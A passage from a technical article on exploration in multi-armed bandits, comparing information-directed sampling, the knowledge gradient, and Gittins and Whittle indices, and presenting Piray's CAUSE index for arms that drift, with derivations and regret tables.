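UCB1 had a regret of 130.7 on the yes/no arms. On the other two problems, a confidence bound with a hand-tuned constant had regrets of 53.8 and 29.1, matching or beating information-directed sampling. The knowledge gradient's regret varied widely between runs. On the yes/no arms, it was below 0.7 in a tenth of the runs and above 159 in another tenth, because the rule sometimes settles permanently on a worse arm. Both knowledge-gradient rules were also given the horizon, which the other rules weren't.

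With shared features, the knowledge gradient was slightly ahead of information-directed sampling over 50 pulls or fewer, but behind by 43.0 to 34.7 over 500 pulls. Information-directed sampling is slow to compute, however. With 70 yes/no arms, the standard version took about 0.19 seconds per decision, several thousand times as long as Thompson sampling.

### A case with a computable optimum

The comparison with other heuristics does not show how far the rule is from optimal. *Information-directed sampling for bandits*, from December 2025, answers this for two coins and two possible states of the world, where the Bellman equation is easy to solve numerically. It adapts the rule to discounting by adding a constant to the information term, and generalizes the ratio with a parameter $\alpha$. The usual squared ratio has $\alpha = 1/2$. As $\alpha$ approaches 0, the rule minimizes plain regret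 per unit of information and explores more.

In the symmetric case, one coin wins with probability $\theta$ and the other with probability $1-\theta$, and the chooser doesn't know which is which. Both coins are equally informative, so choosing by the ratio means choosing whichever looks better, which is also the optimal policy, as in Feldman's 1962 result. Total regret stays finite however patient the chooser is. For $\theta = 0.7$ and a chooser who starts with no preference, it approaches 1.25 as patience increases.

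The rule does worse when one coin is known to be fair and only the other is uncertain. Suppose the uncertain coin wins with probability 0.7 or 0.3 and $\gamma = 0.99$. Solving the one-arm problem shows that the optimal chooser keeps trying this coin until the probability that its win rate is 0.7 falls to about 4%. Under the paper's formulas, the rule stops at about 14% with the squared ratio and at about 9% with $\alpha$ near 0. Both versions stop exploring too early, but the second version's regret still grows at the optimal logarithmic rate as the chooser becomes more patient.

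No value of $\alpha$ is best in every case. The small-$\alpha$ rule is better for most pairs of coins, but it explores too much for some, especially when the chooser is very patient. The paper attributes this to the one-step ratio, which responds to the discount factor differently from the full Bellman equation.

### When waiting changes beliefs

So far an arm has stayed the same while the chooser pulled others. If arms can change unobserved, letting a period pass alters the belief state, and the null action no longer leads back to $b$. Write $b^\circ$ for the belief state after a period with no pull. Subtracting the value of the null action, now $\gamma V(b^\circ)$, from the value of each pull gives the score

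$$\bar\mu_a(b) + \gamma\Big(\mathbb{E}[V(b')\mid b,a] - V(b^\circ)\Big).$$

This still ranks the arms correctly, because it subtracts the same amount from each. The bonus also remains a value of information. The new beliefs average to $b^\circ$ over the possible results of a pull, so Jensen's inequality again makes the bonus non-negative. Subtracting $V(b)$ instead would mix the value of the observation with the effect of time passing.

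Suppose an uncertain arm pays 1 in its good state and 0 in its bad state, and switches between them with probability 0.1 after every period, whether or not it is pulled. The alternative is a known arm that pays 0.5, and $\gamma = 0.9$. After the uncertain arm pays 0, the probability that it is good is 0.10 in the next period, then 0.18, then 0.24. This probability approaches 0.5 but never reaches it, so a chooser who looks only at immediate reward never goes back, and expects a total discounted reward of 5 from then on. The best plan, worth 5.60, is to pull the known arm four times and then try the uncertain arm again.

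Peter Whittle proposed an index for such arms in 1988. In his one-arm problem, the chooser either pulls the arm or rests it and collects a payment $\lambda$ for that period. Resting isn't permanent, since the arm keeps changing and may become worth pulling again. The Whittle index $W$ is the payment at which pulling and resting are equally good. (It is well defined only if raising the payment never turns resting from the better choice into the worse one.) At that payment

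$$W + \gamma V(b^\circ;W) = \bar\mu + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(b';W)],$$

and moving one term across gives

$$W = \bar\mu + \gamma\Big(\mathbb{E}[V(b';W)] - V(b^\circ;W)\Big).$$

This is the redefined null-action score applied to one arm at the point of indifference. If the arm doesn't change while resting, $b^\circ = b$ and the formula becomes the Gittins identity. For the switching arm it gives these values:

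| Periods since the arm paid 0 | Expected reward | Whittle index | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.20 |

The bonus is zero in the first row because, at a payment of 0.10, the chooser would pull the arm in every later period whatever they saw now. The index passes 0.5 in the fifth period, which is when a chooser following the best plan returns to the arm. The bonus of a neglected arm rises here for a good reason, because what the chooser knew about the arm is going out of date. UCB1's bonus rises in the same way even when the arms never change.

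The Whittle index gives the optimal choice when there is one changing arm and one known arm, because the one-arm problem that defines the index is then the full decision problem. When several arms change, the index is only a heuristic, and finding the exact optimum is intractable in general.

### Drift and noise pull the bonus in opposite directions

Payam Piray's *Not all uncertainty is alike* (2026) studies arms whose means drift as random walks. Between periods each mean moves by a normal amount with variance $v$, which the paper calls volatility, and each reward adds noise with variance $s$, which it calls stochasticity. If the belief about an arm has mean $m$ and variance $P$, a period without a pull leaves $m$ alone and raises the variance to $P + v$. A pull moves the estimate by a random amount with variance

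$$\frac{(P+v)^2}{P+v+s}.$$

With $P = s = 1$, this is 0.5 if $v = 0$ and 1.33 if $v = 1$. Raising $s$ to 9 lowers the value for $v = 1$ to 0.36.

Piray defines the arm's index by the retirement problem, with the drift included. Adding a constant to every reward adds the same constant to the index, so the index is $m$ plus a bonus that depends only on $P$, $v$, $s$ and $\gamma$. The paper proves that more noise never raises this bonus and more drift never lowers it. Yao's argument for noise, which adds artificial noise to cleaner data, still works when the mean drifts.

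The proof for drift extends the backward induction that Yu used for less familiar arms. More drift makes the next estimate more variable and leaves more uncertainty after the pull, and neither effect can lower the arm's value. The extended proof adds that drift continues after the pull, so every later belief also has at least as high a value as it would with less drift.

Both results hold $P$ fixed, but in practice it isn't. For an arm pulled in every period with $v = 4$, the variance settles at 4.3 if $s = 9$ and at 58 if $s = 900$. So a noisier arm has a smaller bonus for the same uncertainty, but it is usually more uncertain too.

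Piray's practical rule, CAUSE, makes this visible because it has a closed form:

$$m + \frac{P+v}{2}\cdot\frac{S}{\sqrt{1+\frac{\pi}{8}(P+v)S^2}}.$$

The factor $S$ grows with patience and falls with both $s$ and $v$, but the bonus still rises with $v` because the $P + v$ in front outweighs the fall in $S$. At $\gamma = 0.95$ and $v = 4$, raising $s$ from 9 to 900 lowers the bonus from 1.07 to 0.60 if $P$ stays at 4.3. If $P$ rises to its new settled value, the bonus rises to 3.7 instead.

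The derivation of CAUSE starts from imaginary successes rather than the value of information. It attaches one to each future reward, more probable when the reward is high, and estimates the arm's mean as if all of them had occurred. The bonus approximates the resulting increase in the estimate. As a result, it depends slightly on the units of reward. For an arm with belief N(0, 1), noise variance 1 and no drift, the bonus is 0.79 at $\gamma = 0.95$. Measuring rewards in units ten times as large should reduce it to 0.079, but the formula gives 0.062.

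The next table shows the discounted regret of several rules in Piray's simulations, averaged over 1,000 runs with four arms and $\gamma = 0.95$. In the noise column, $s$ is 9 or 900 and every arm drifts equally. In the drift column, $v$ is 1 or 100 and every arm is equally noisy. In the mixed column, both $s$ and $v$ vary moderately.

| Rule | Mixed | Noise differs | Drift differs |
|---|---|---|---|
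| CAUSE | 39.2 | 74.0 | 103.3 |
| Whittle index | 39.3 | 74.7 | 107.1 |
| Gittins index | 42.6 | 74.1 | 125.0 |
| UCB (two standard deviations) | 47.4 | 100.1 | 139.5 |
| Thompson sampling | 56.7 | 104.8 | 141.8 |
| No exploration | 59.5 | 84.5 | 323.3 |

When arms differ only in noise, UCB and Thompson sampling do worse than never exploring, because they pull uncertain arms that provide little information. The Gittins index handles noise well but does less well when arms differ in drift, because it treats an arm as unchanged while others are pulled. Information-directed sampling scored 43.4, 87.5 and 115.4, but this version counted information about the pulled arm's mean instead of about which arm is best.

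CAUSE loses its lead over the Whittle index with eight or more arms, where the two are mostly tied and the Whittle index is slightly ahead when drift differs. Piray could compute the optimal policy for two arms. In two mixed problems, the optimal policy's regret was 16.8 and 16.6 and CAUSE's was 17.1 and 17.0, differences within sampling error.

Every rule in the table was given each arm's $v$ and $s$, which a real chooser would have to estimate from the same rewards. Mistakes in these estimates lead to poor choices because drift and noise both make rewards vary but require opposite responses. In a further experiment, a CAUSE agent that attributed almost all variation to drift explored the noisiest arms 2.6 times as often as one that estimated both drift and noise.
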